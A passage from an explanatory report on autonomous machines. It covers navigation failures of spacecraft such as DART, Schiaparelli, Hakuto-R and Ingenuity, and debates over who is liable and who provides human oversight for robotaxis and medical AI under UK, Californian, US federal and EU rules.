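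A satellite can also change its plans based on its own images. From the mid-2000s until it retired in 2017, NASA's Earth Observing-1 searched its images for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods. If it found one, an onboard planner could drop a less important observation and schedule another look on a later orbit. Scientists had defined what counted as an event and how important each kind was, and the satellite's software used those rules to select the next place to photograph before anyone on the ground knew that a volcano had erupted.

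### Under an Antarctic glacier

In January 2009, a British vehicle called Autosub3 made six trips beneath the floating end of Pine Island Glacier in West Antarctica. It travelled about 500 kilometres under the ice in all, reaching about 60 kilometres in from the open sea. Scientists wanted to know how warm seawater was reaching the glacier and melting it from below. The vehicle's measurements revealed a seabed ridge where the glacier had once rested.

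Engineers on the ship chose the route before each launch. Autosub3 had to follow it without satellite navigation, so it measured its speed by bouncing sound off the seabed and its direction with a gyroscope. As with the rover, its position error grew with distance. It adjusted its depth to stay a set distance from the seabed or the ice. If sonar detected an obstacle, it could back off and try again, and if the gap between ice and seabed became too narrow, it turned round and headed out.

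Autosub3 could decide less about its work than Perseverance can, but it needed a more demanding fallback. A rover that is unsure what to do can stop and wait for the next day's instructions, whereas a vehicle that stops under an ice shelf is out of reach and may drift up against the ice and stay there. It is safe only in open water, so after a fault it has to keep navigating for hours to get back there.

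### What people still do

People set the goals for all these machines. For Perseverance, they also decide which rocks are worth drilling, mark the sand on the map, and review what the rover did. JPL's planners use the replay of the December drive to understand why the software chose one path over another, which helps them judge whether the settings are right.

Engineers also do most of the diagnosis when something breaks. The Remote Agent tried to identify a fault and work around it in flight, but Perseverance usually responds to a mechanical problem by stopping. In early 2024, engineers found that the brakes on some of its steering motors were closing while the motors were still turning too fast. Each motor could safely take only five such events over the mission, and one had already had three. The team halted driving for about two weeks, traced the cause to pairs of brakes that shared a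 control channel, and changed nine settings. Later that year, the rover had a series of new steering faults, and Maimone and colleagues found that one cause was a side effect of changes made to protect the brakes.

Perseverance needs many more people per machine than a robotaxi service does. Up to 60 engineers have worked on the rover's robotic operations, whereas Waymo had one remote assistant on duty for about every 43 cars. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the engineers also run the rover's arm and drill and do not all work at once. Still, the rover clearly needs a large staff even though it chooses three-quarters of its own route. The team lost 25 people in the period to December 2025, and because of budget cuts, the mission replaced only 40 percent of them. JPL says that the AI-planned routes and the new positioning system should both reduce the remaining team's work.

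## What went wrong when distant machines could not be corrected

A distant machine has to estimate its position from its own sensors, and a wrong estimate can ruin every decision that follows. This happened to NASA's DART satellite in 2005, Europe's Schiaparelli Mars lander in 2016, the Japanese company ispace's Moon lander in 2023 and the Ingenuity Mars helicopter in 2024. In each case, the software acted on a wrong estimate of the craft's position or movement, without human intervention.

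All four used conventional software, in which engineers had written the rules and set the limits. Ingenuity's software came closest to what people now call AI, because it tracked features in camera images, but it also followed a fixed procedure. None of the investigations traced a failure to a learned component, so these failures are evidence about machines that act without supervision, whether or not they use machine learning.

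### The DART collision

NASA launched DART on 15 April 2005 to show that a spacecraft could approach another satellite and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. (A later NASA mission of the same name deliberately hit an asteroid.) The 2005 spacecraft instead struck its target, a working communications satellite called MUBLCOM, less than 11 hours into a 24-hour mission, according to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*.

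Navigation software usually predicts where a craft should be, compares this with what the sensors measure, and blends the two. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

new estimate = prediction + gain × (measurement − prediction)

If the prediction is 100 metres and the measurement is 120 metres, a gain of 0.5 gives a new estimate of 110 metres, while a gain of 0.1 gives 102 metres. A low gain limits errors from a noisy sensor but corrects a bad prediction slowly. Engineers lowered DART's gain shortly before launch and, under schedule pressure, did not test the change properly.

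In orbit, the predictions and measurements differed so much that the software reset itself and started again from the GPS receiver's readings. The receiver's speed reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres per second. This was a known fault, but the team had never installed the correction, and the simulations before launch had assumed a perfect receiver. Left uncorrected, an error of that size throws a position estimate off by more than 100 metres in three minutes. The low gain kept the software from recovering, so it reset about every three minutes for the rest of the mission. The thrusters wasted fuel by repeatedly firing in response to the false positions.

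DART's main close-range sensor bounced laser light off the target satellite. The software would use this sensor to measure distance only after the craft had flown through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. From then on it had an accurate direction to the satellite but no accurate distance, so it steered straight at the satellite.

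The collision-avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact, but it used the same faulty navigation data. At impact, DART was approaching at 1.5 metres per second, while its software estimated that the satellite, MUBLCOM, was 130 metres away and receding. Nearly four minutes later, the software calculated that the fuel had run out, although about 30 percent was left, and began the planned departure. MUBLCOM ended up in a higher orbit and worked again after an automatic reset.

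*A Wealth of Errors Led to DART Spacecraft’s Failure, Chief Investigator Says* quotes Scott Croomes, who chaired the investigation, as saying there was "not one single cause". Removing any one of the immediate causes would have prevented the accident.

### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

Schiaparelli reached Mars on 19 October 2016 to test a landing system for a later European rover. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) gives the inquiry's timeline. Two European Space Agency accounts, *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016) and *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017), add some of the heights and speeds.

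| Time (UTC) | The lander | The software |
|---|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | Releases its parachute about 12 km up, and swings sharply as it opens | Soon calculates that the lander is almost upside down |
| 14:46:03 | Drops its front heat shield at 7.8 km | Keeps the wrong angle |
| 14:46:19 | Switches on its radar, which measures distance correctly | Calculates an altitude below ground, which conflicts with its other data |
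| 14:46:46 | Is still descending normally under the parachute | Accepts the radar data despite the conflict, and begins the final descent |
| 14:46:49 | Drops the parachute and rear shell | Has calculated that the lander is low enough to do so |
| 14:46:51 to 14:46:54 | Fires its thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30, and starts to fall from 3.7 km | Calculates that it no longer needs them |
| 14:47:28 | Hits the ground at about 540 km/h | Has already switched on the equipment for use after landing |

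The trouble began when the parachute opened and the lander turned faster than its rotation sensor could measure. The sensor raised a warning flag, and while the flag was up, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at the maximum rate. In fact it was swinging back and forth about two and a half times a second.

Engineers believed the flag would last 15 milliseconds. At 150 degrees per second, a rate their simulations had shown to be possible, that would have produced an error of about 2 degrees. The flag lasted much longer, and the error grew to about 165 degrees. When the project accepted the sensor from its supplier, nobody had measured how long the flag lasted.

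The software calculated the lander's altitude by multiplying the radar distance by the cosine of the lander's angle from the vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a true distance of 3.7 kilometres straight down becomes an altitude of about −3.6 kilometres. The same error stopped the thrusters, which were meant to switch off when the lander's energy, calculated from its height and speed, was low enough. The large negative height met that condition immediately.

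The software detected that its data conflicted. Its designers had expected any conflict to come from the radar, but landing without the radar was impossible, so they designed the software to use it anyway after five seconds. They had not considered that the angle might be wrong.

### Hakuto-R and the crater rim

ispace's first lander, Hakuto-R Mission 1, began its descent to the Moon at 00:40 Japanese time on 26 April 2023, from about 100 kilometres up. According to ispace (2023), it slowed to less than 1 metre per second and stayed upright, as planned. The software then put its altitude at zero, when it was still about 5 kilometres above the ground.

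On the way, the lander had crossed the rim of a crater, where the ground drops by about 3 kilometres, and the measured altitude rose sharply. To protect against a broken sensor, the software rejected any reading too far from its own estimate. It therefore treated the altitude readings as faulty and ignored them from then on. In terms of the equation above, this set the gain for that sensor to zero.

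The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel. At less than 1 metre per second, the remaining 5 kilometres would have taken well over an hour. A fall from that height in the Moon's gravity takes about 80 seconds and ends at roughly 460 km/h.

ispace partly blames a change of landing site after the main design review in February 2021. Its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the new route. Mehta (2023), in *Moon Monday #129*, reports a fuller account from the company's chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, who said that ispace had tested extensively for an earlier site on a plain and picked the crater only a month before launch.

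### Ingenuity's last flight

Ingenuity measured its speed by tracking pebbles and other features on the ground with a downward-facing camera. On 18 January 2024 it made its 72nd flight, a short vertical hop over steep ripples of sand. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) reports that it climbed to 12 metres, hovered, and began to descend 19 seconds into the flight. About a second later, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and out of contact.

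Investigators think Ingenuity was most likely moving sideways too fast when it touched down on a slope, which made it tip abruptly and put enough strain on all four blades to snap them. According to SpaceNews, Håvard Grip, its first chief pilot, said the root cause was "visually bland terrain", possibly combined with the steep slopes. There is less evidence than for the other three cases, and JPL accepts that other explanations also fit the data.

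On Ingenuity's sixth flight, in May 2021, the helicopter lost a single camera image after about 54 seconds, and every later image had the wrong timestamp. According to NASA, the software then kept correcting for errors that did not exist. Ingenuity still landed safely because its engineers, expecting dust to spoil the pictures, had programmed it to stop using the camera just before touchdown, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Mars Helicopter Lands Safely After Serious Inflight Anomaly*. This did not save the 72nd flight, probably because the helicopter was already moving sideways too fast when it reached that point.

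### Whether a live link would have helped

| Machine | Time in which someone could have acted | Radio round trip | Could a person have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DART | More than two hours | Well under a second, when in contact | Probably, by ordering it to back away |
| Schiaparelli | About 85 seconds, from the wrong angle to the loss of the parachute | At least 6 minutes | No; very doubtful even with no delay |
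| Hakuto-R | From the crater rim until the fuel ran low | About 2.6 seconds | Possibly, with the raw sensor readings |
| Ingenuity | About 12 seconds | At least 6 minutes | No |

The strongest case for human control is DART, a spacecraft that was orbiting the Earth. Staff on the ground noticed navigation problems during the first eight hours and later saw it using too much fuel, but they could not intervene because DART could not receive commands. NASA says that DART's designers thought this fitted the aim of demonstrating autonomy. The staff did not realise that a collision was coming, but ordering DART to retreat would not have required knowing how close it was.

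Schiaparelli's data reached an orbiter in real time, but even when Mars is closest to Earth, a signal takes longer to make the round trip than the lander spent descending under its parachute. With no delay, a controller would have had about 30 seconds between the first radar reading and the parachute's release to notice the impossible altitude, work out the cause and override the software, and a rule programmed in advance could have done this faster.

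It is less clear whether people could have corrected Hakuto-R. ispace states that the descent matched expectations until the scheduled landing time of about 1:43, which suggests that its staff were following the lander's own estimate of its altitude. A live link does little to help controllers catch an error if it carries only the machine's conclusions. A controller who compared the readings the lander had rejected with a map of the crater might have seen the mistake, but would have had to act while there was still enough fuel to land.

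### Sensors, checks and simulations

After the DART collision, investigators recommended that future craft of this kind detect an approaching collision with sensors completely independent of those used for navigation. In *Landing is only the beginning*, Kelso (2026), a former Space Shuttle flight director, similarly argues that engineers should design Moon landers to cope with sensor failures and combine sensors that do different jobs. A second copy of the same sensor gives less protection. Schiaparelli's project gave up its duplicate electronics partly for lack of money, but a second, identical rotation sensor with the same long-lasting warning flag would probably have produced the same error.

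The Schiaparelli inquiry proposed several plausibility checks, which compare a result with what is physically possible. For example, the software could reject a negative altitude, or a drop from 3.7 kilometres to below ground within a second. The radar echoes also showed that the lander was not upside down, because the radar could not have received echoes from the ground in that position. Tolker-Nielsen reports the inquiry's view that the software could have used the radar to recover the correct angle, and that Schiaparelli might still have landed.

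A check also has to lead to the right response. Schiaparelli's and Hakuto-R's software both detected conflicting data, but Schiaparelli's kept using the wrong angle and Hakuto-R's rejected the correct altitude. Two sources can reveal a disagreement, but software often needs a third to determine which one is wrong. ispace could also have designed Hakuto-R's filter to re-evaluate the rejected sensor when its readings stayed consistent, though a broken sensor can give consistent readings too.

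Engineers had tested these craft in many simulations, but the simulations contained the same mistakes as the designs. For Schiaparelli, they used the Monte Carlo method, in which a computer runs the landing many times with small random changes to conditions such as the wind. Their model of the parachute left out the way its area pulses as it opens at supersonic speed, and more runs could not correct that omission. When NASA ran its own parachute model after the crash, the simulated lander turned too fast for the sensor in many of the runs. The inquiry wanted engineers to deliberately test the worst plausible combinations of conditions as well as random ones.

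Real recordings can make simulations more accurate. ESA's *LandCam-X* (2026) describes a camera due to fly on a commercial Moon lander in late 2026. It will film the descent while the lander records its position and speed, so engineers on Earth can recreate the landing and use it to test navigation software.

### Safe mode

Most spacecraft respond to a serious fault by entering safe mode. The craft stops its planned work, switches off nonessential equipment, turns its solar panels to the Sun if it has them, and waits for instructions. This gives people hours or days to find the problem. In July 2015, NASA's New Horizons probe went into safe mode ten days before it was due to pass Pluto. A message and its reply took about nine hours, but engineers restored the probe in time for the encounter.

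Safe mode depends on having somewhere safe to wait. A probe between planets can drift for days, but a lander falling towards the ground cannot wait, and a helicopter has to land first. DART's closest thing to a safe mode was an automatic departure into a lower-risk orbit. It worked as designed, but low fuel triggered it, so it began after the collision. A fallback can also fail if it relies on the same bad estimate as the rest of the system, as it did when the Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a woman underneath it.

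### Landing with a map

A lander can avoid some of these errors by looking for landmarks. In terrain-relative navigation, a camera photographs the ground during the descent, and the computer matches craters and rocks in the pictures to an onboard map. This shows where the lander is, so it can steer away from dangerous ground. Global Science's *Terrain Relative Navigation, la tecnologia per l’atterraggio autonomo* describes how the Perseverance rover used this method in 2021 to correct its path and avoid the most dangerous parts of Jezero Crater.

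Japan's SLIM lander landed on the Moon in January 2024. It navigated by matching craters in its pictures with an onboard map, and came down about 55 metres from its target. But one of its two main engines had failed shortly before, and it ended up on its nose.

A map that showed the crater rim could have prepared Hakuto-R's software for a sudden change in altitude. A map would have been less useful to Ingenuity, because the sand lacked features for a computer to match. Lidar may help over such terrain because it does not need to track visible details. In August 2026, NASA simulated lunar descents by flying a drone over a dry lake in California. The drone carried a system that builds a height map as it descends and diverts if the chosen landing spot looks unsafe. The test did not establish how the system will perform on the Moon.

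### What does not transfer to cars and clinics

Nobody was near these machines when they failed, and the organisations that sent them had accepted the risk of losing them. NASA chose DART as a cheap, high-risk experiment, but became less willing to accept failure as the cost rose from a planned $47 million to $110 million. ispace had bought insurance. Ingenuity had made 72 flights, far more than the five its engineers had planned. DART is a partial exception because it hit another satellite that was still working.

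ESA's director general pointed out that if Schiaparelli had landed safely, engineers would probably not have found its other weaknesses. A space agency can reasonably treat a crashed test lander as a lesson, but a robotaxi company or hospital cannot treat an injured person that way. Robotaxi companies and hospitals also have less excuse for leaving people out of decisions, because a car can often stop and request help, and a clinic can send a doubtful case to a specialist.

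DART's collision avoidance failed because it relied on the same position estimate as the steering. The warning about shared data also applies to driverless cars. Waymo's validation layer has a similar weakness because it relies on the rest of the software to detect pedestrians.

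## Who is responsible when no person is in control

In September 2025, police officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo with nobody in the driver's seat after they saw it make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light. The officers could not issue a ticket because, at the time, California police could cite only a licensed person for a moving violation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026).

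A driver who breaks traffic law can get a ticket, and can lose their licence for repeated offences. If a driver hurts someone, the driver or their insurer has to pay compensation. When there is no driver, lawmakers have to decide who faces the penalties and who pays the compensation. The passenger only chose a destination, and a remote assistant may never have seen the junction where the car turned. Many engineers worked on the software, and perhaps none of them could have predicted the turn. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, wrote in 1996 about this "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a computer system that it is hard to hold any of them to account.

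### Why blame falls on the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, people often blame whoever was closest to the machine. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish thinks human operators can similarly protect a technology by absorbing the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

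One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps, which made the accident much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble. Newspapers still mostly blamed human error.

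Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and one of the pilots pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid, so the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the warning started again. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this plane. American news reports focused on the pilots.

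Elish traces part of the problem to regulation. An autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the autopilot has officially worked as it should, and only the pilot is left to blame. A Level 3 car also hands over to a person, so it could create the same situation.

Elish expected self-driving cars to produce similar cases, and discussed the Uber safety driver in Tempe. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This fits Elish's prediction, but the driver had been watching television and deserved some of the blame. The plant operators and pilots in Elish's other cases also made real mistakes, as she accepts. She claims they received more blame than their control over events justified, which is difficult to measure. Because she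 chose famous accidents, her paper cannot show how often this happens.

Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability. She argues that blame can affect liability, because press coverage and accident reports influence how courts and regulators understand a new technology. People who blame themselves for an accident may also never use their legal rights.

### Assigning responsibility in advance

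Lawmakers could prevent much of this by deciding who is responsible before anyone gets hurt. Elish describes a case in which the manufacturer did take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. A software error caused its display to show that a dose had not been delivered when it had, so technicians gave it again. Patients and their families sued the manufacturer.

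Elish suggests two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. They could tell that the machine had malfunctioned only from patients who felt pain. The accidents also became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault.

It should be easier to hold a company responsible for a robotaxi than for a car with a safety driver, because a robotaxi has no operator on board to blame. Some companies have volunteered to take responsibility. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. The promise would cost Volvo little if its cars rarely crashed, which gave the company a reason to prevent crashes. But a company can withdraw such a promise, and the promise does not stop a prosecutor from charging the person in the driver's seat.

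### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

In Britain, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, regulators may authorise a car as self-driving only if a company, usually the manufacturer or software developer, takes general responsibility for how it drives. The car must also be able to drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it in case they need to intervene immediately, which rules out Level 2 systems.

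Some authorised cars will have a "user in charge", a person in the driver's seat who may stop watching the road but must take over if the car signals them to. On journeys with "no user in charge", such as a robotaxi ride, nobody in the car has that duty. A licensed operator must detect and respond to problems, which in practice means employing remote staff.

The user in charge cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. According to SHMA, a British law firm, the authorised company is primarily responsible instead. The older Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which is still in force, covers compensation.

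| What happens | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The car runs a red light while driving itself | The authorised company, which regulators can fine or strip of its authorisation |
| The car requests a takeover, the time allowed runs out, and it then breaks the law | The user in charge, like any other driver |
| The car is uninsured or has worn tyres | The user in charge |
| A robotaxi breaks down with no user in charge | The licensed operator |
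| The car injures someone while driving itself | The insurer pays first, and can then claim against the company |

An injured person therefore has to show that the automated car caused the accident, but not which part of the software was at fault.

The immunity addresses Elish's concern for most of a journey, but less well when the car hands control back to the driver. In Eriksson and Stanton's simulator, drivers under no pressure took up to 25.7 seconds to resume control. If a car allowed only ten seconds, the slowest drivers would become legally responsible before they had resumed control. The immunity will be more or less fair depending on how much time regulators require each car to give the driver.

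This suits people who want to remove the driver, since the company takes responsibility and nobody has to watch the road. Mindell could also find support in the operator's licence, which gives legal duties to people who work away from the car. It offers much less to those who want someone always able to intervene, because on a journey with no user in charge they have to rely on the company having made the car safe enough beforehand.

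The Act requires the government to set safety principles that aim to make driverless cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher and harder to measure than Waymo's human benchmark, which includes drunk and distracted drivers.

The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, and senior managers can be liable too. This could apply if a company gave British regulators an incomplete account of a crash, as Cruise did in California.

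Most of this is not yet in operation. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* is due to bring the full system into effect in 2027, and Burges Salmon, another law firm, expects this in the second half of the year. The rules on permits for automated taxi and bus services came into force early, on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*, so that companies could run small commercial pilots. A consultation on the safety principles closed on 9 September, according to Lewis Silkin. New limits on how companies advertise automated vehicles start on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*.

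### California's notices to companies

California closed the gap that the San Bruno officers had found on 1 July 2026. Police who see a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The officer may tell the car's remote operator that a notice is coming.
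2. The officer leaves it with the car's registration papers, or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene.
3. The company has to send it to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as potentially dangerous.
4. The DMV reviews the incident and investigates if necessary.

The procedure sets no fine for the traffic violation itself. But if a company misses the deadline or cannot correct the behaviour, the DMV can restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, Jacobs reports in *California just gave police a way to ticket Waymo and other robotaxis*. The DMV can also limit where and how fast the cars drive.

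The threat to Waymo's permit matters more than a fine would, because the company can easily afford traffic fines. Its cars in Austin kept passing stopped school buses despite repeated citations, but California's freeway ban in November 2026 took its driverless cars off those roads at once. According to CBS News, the ban will last until Waymo has shown that its corrections work. But the DMV had imposed an earlier restriction and Waymo had made changes after similar incidents in May, so a regulator that can stop a fleet may still fail to recognise an adequate repair.

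The new rules also give remote staff more to do. Companies must answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds and move a car out of an emergency area within two minutes of being told to. Dave Cortese, a state senator, wants to limit how many cars each remote operator may monitor. "If you don't have a driver in the car, where is the nearest human?" he asked in CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*.

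A limit of this kind would give those who favour human control a supervisor with fewer distractions, but it might also make that supervisor the next person to blame. If a remote assistant's wrong answer sent a car past a stopped school bus in California, as happened in Texas in January 2026, the notice would go to the company. That seems right, because the company decides what assistants can see, how long they have to answer and whether anyone checks their answers.

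### Cars built without controls

Some new robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals, so passengers cannot take over and cannot fairly be blamed for failing to. American vehicle standards mostly assume a human driver. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles as compliant, and NHTSA can exempt up to 2,500 noncompliant vehicles per manufacturer each year.

Zoox at first certified its own vehicle. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022 and in effect closed it in 2025 by granting a first exemption. Zoox had to remove or cover any claim that the vehicle met all federal standards, according to Just Auto.

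In July 2026 NHTSA granted a wider exemption that allows commercial service until 31 July 2028. It covers parts of eight standards, including those on windscreen wipers, rear visibility, brakes and crash protection. To grant it, the agency had to find that requiring full compliance would prevent the sale of a vehicle at least as safe overall as a compliant one.

Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years but cannot sell them to the public, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*. The company must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where it operates and keep all its remote operators in the United States. NHTSA will issue authorisations that can expand as the technology matures, and can withdraw the exemption if serious safety problems appear.

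These conditions matter because the standards cover the vehicle, not how well its software drives. Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, said Zoox's systems exceeded the equivalent requirements, but the agency still wanted to make sure the driving software would "operate appropriately". He expects the first federal standards for such software by the end of the Trump administration. Until then, NHTSA depends on exemption conditions, investigations and recalls. In July, after Morrison warned companies that their cars were obstructing emergency services, Zoox recalled its 105 vehicles because they might not detect heavy smoke.

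Tesla has avoided the exemption process. On 3 September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with a small number of Cybercabs, which it had certified as meeting all "applicable" standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (NHTSA, 2026) covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and examines how far Tesla relied on a decision that some standards do not apply to a car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors.

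If NHTSA accepts Tesla's reading, the company can build any number of Cybercabs without the conditions placed on Zoox. Michael Brooks, head of the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, sees no "reasonable interpretation" under which the car complies, according to Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*. But the rules are changing in Tesla's favor. Mint's *Tesla Cybercab under federal scrutiny* reports that in June NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in some self-driving vehicles.

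Zoox and NHTSA agreed in advance what the company must report and when it must stop. Tesla judged its own compliance, and regulators began to examine its reasons on the day passengers got in. Even if a Cybercab can drive safely, Tesla's approach is a poor way to settle responsibility. People who want to remove the driver have good reason to prefer Zoox's approach, because their argument depends on showing that a machine is safe enough before it works alone.

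### Liability for a wrong diagnosis or prescription

A doctor who uses software for advice is normally still responsible for the diagnosis, but an autonomous eye test produces a diagnosis without a doctor. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020), Michael Abràmoff and two colleagues argued that the maker of such a system should be liable for its errors, and Abràmoff's company accepted that liability for its own test.

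The American Medical Association reached a similar conclusion in 2019, although it prefers AI that assists doctors. Its policy is that developers of autonomous systems must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and carry suitable insurance. People can therefore agree that developers should be liable when no doctor is in control, even if they disagree about whether a doctor should be.

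A maker's promise covers only errors the software makes when a clinic uses it as authorised. A clinic that tests patients outside the approved group, or forgets to tell someone about a referral, may itself be responsible for the result.

It is also unclear when a wrong result counts as a fault. If a doctor misses a disease, a court can ask what a competent colleague would have seen. The maker of the eye test has published how many cases the test missed in the 2018 trial, so if the software misses a disease, the company can reply that the test performed as described. A patient who lost their sight might then get nothing, unless the maker had agreed to pay for every missed case, not just those caused by a defect.

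The European Union has made such claims somewhat easier, though only for patients who discover the mistake. Its revised product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. A court may also presume that a product was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove.

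In Utah, Doctronic has malpractice insurance for the software that renews prescriptions. This makes an injured patient more likely to be paid, but it does not settle who was at fault. For now, doctors approve every renewal, so a patient might blame the doctor who signed it. Elish's argument applies to that doctor, who sees only the information the chatbot collected. Once most renewals are issued without a doctor's review, the company's insurance will matter more. An insurer would then have a financial reason to check the software's error rate, but only if injured patients made claims.

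### The duty of human oversight in Europe

The EU's AI Act takes the side of those who want to keep someone able to intervene. Article 14 requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person who does this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
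- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- stop it in a way that leaves it in a safe state.

The amount of oversight depends on the risk, the setting and how autonomous the system is, so Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

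These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

The EU's AI Act does not itself require anyone to supervise a robotaxi. Its human oversight requirements, in Article 14, do not apply directly to cars, which remain under separate EU vehicle laws. The European Commission only has to take the requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

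The duty applies more directly to medical devices than to cars. AI counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent assessment before sale. IDx-DR, ChestLink and DERM are all in classes that normally need this assessment, and the later date, August 2028, applies to them. In December 2025 the Commission proposed treating medical devices more like cars, which would make the duty indirect for them too.

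Article 14 is hard to apply to an autonomous eye test. The staff member who takes the photographs can reject a result and refer the patient anyway, but cannot judge from the retina whether the software is right. A clinic might comply by having a specialist review a sample of results and suspend the test if errors increase. That specialist would oversee the system as a whole but could not stop an individual patient from being sent home with a wrong all-clear.

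Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, criticised this kind of rule in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people cannot reliably do the oversight the policies require. He also thought the policies do harm, because promising human oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms and shifts responsibility for the algorithms' errors to front-line staff. He proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned, then submit both to public review.

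Green wrote about decisions such as who receives welfare or stays in jail, where people often disagree about the right answer, but his criticism also applies to the instruction to "remain aware" of automation bias. In Dratsch's mammogram experiment, wrong suggestions often misled even very experienced radiologists. Telling them about the bias might have helped a little, but the law sets no minimum for how many mistakes an overseer must catch.

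Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, accepts much of the evidence against human overseers but defends keeping them. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he compares them to elected officials, whom democracies also expect to make mistakes. Democracies limit officials' powers, make them give reasons and let others review their decisions, and Laux would treat overseers similarly. Supporters of Article 14 can add that it places the first duty on the maker, who has to build a system that a person can understand and stop. Uber's test car, which warned its driver far too late, would probably not have met that requirement.

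The MASAI trial supports this defence, because its designers decided which scans needed a second radiologist and then measured the results. A hospital could similarly test its overseers by secretly adding known errors to the software's output and counting how many they catch. If the overseers caught very few, the hospital would have no good reason to treat them as a safeguard or to blame them for the next mistake.
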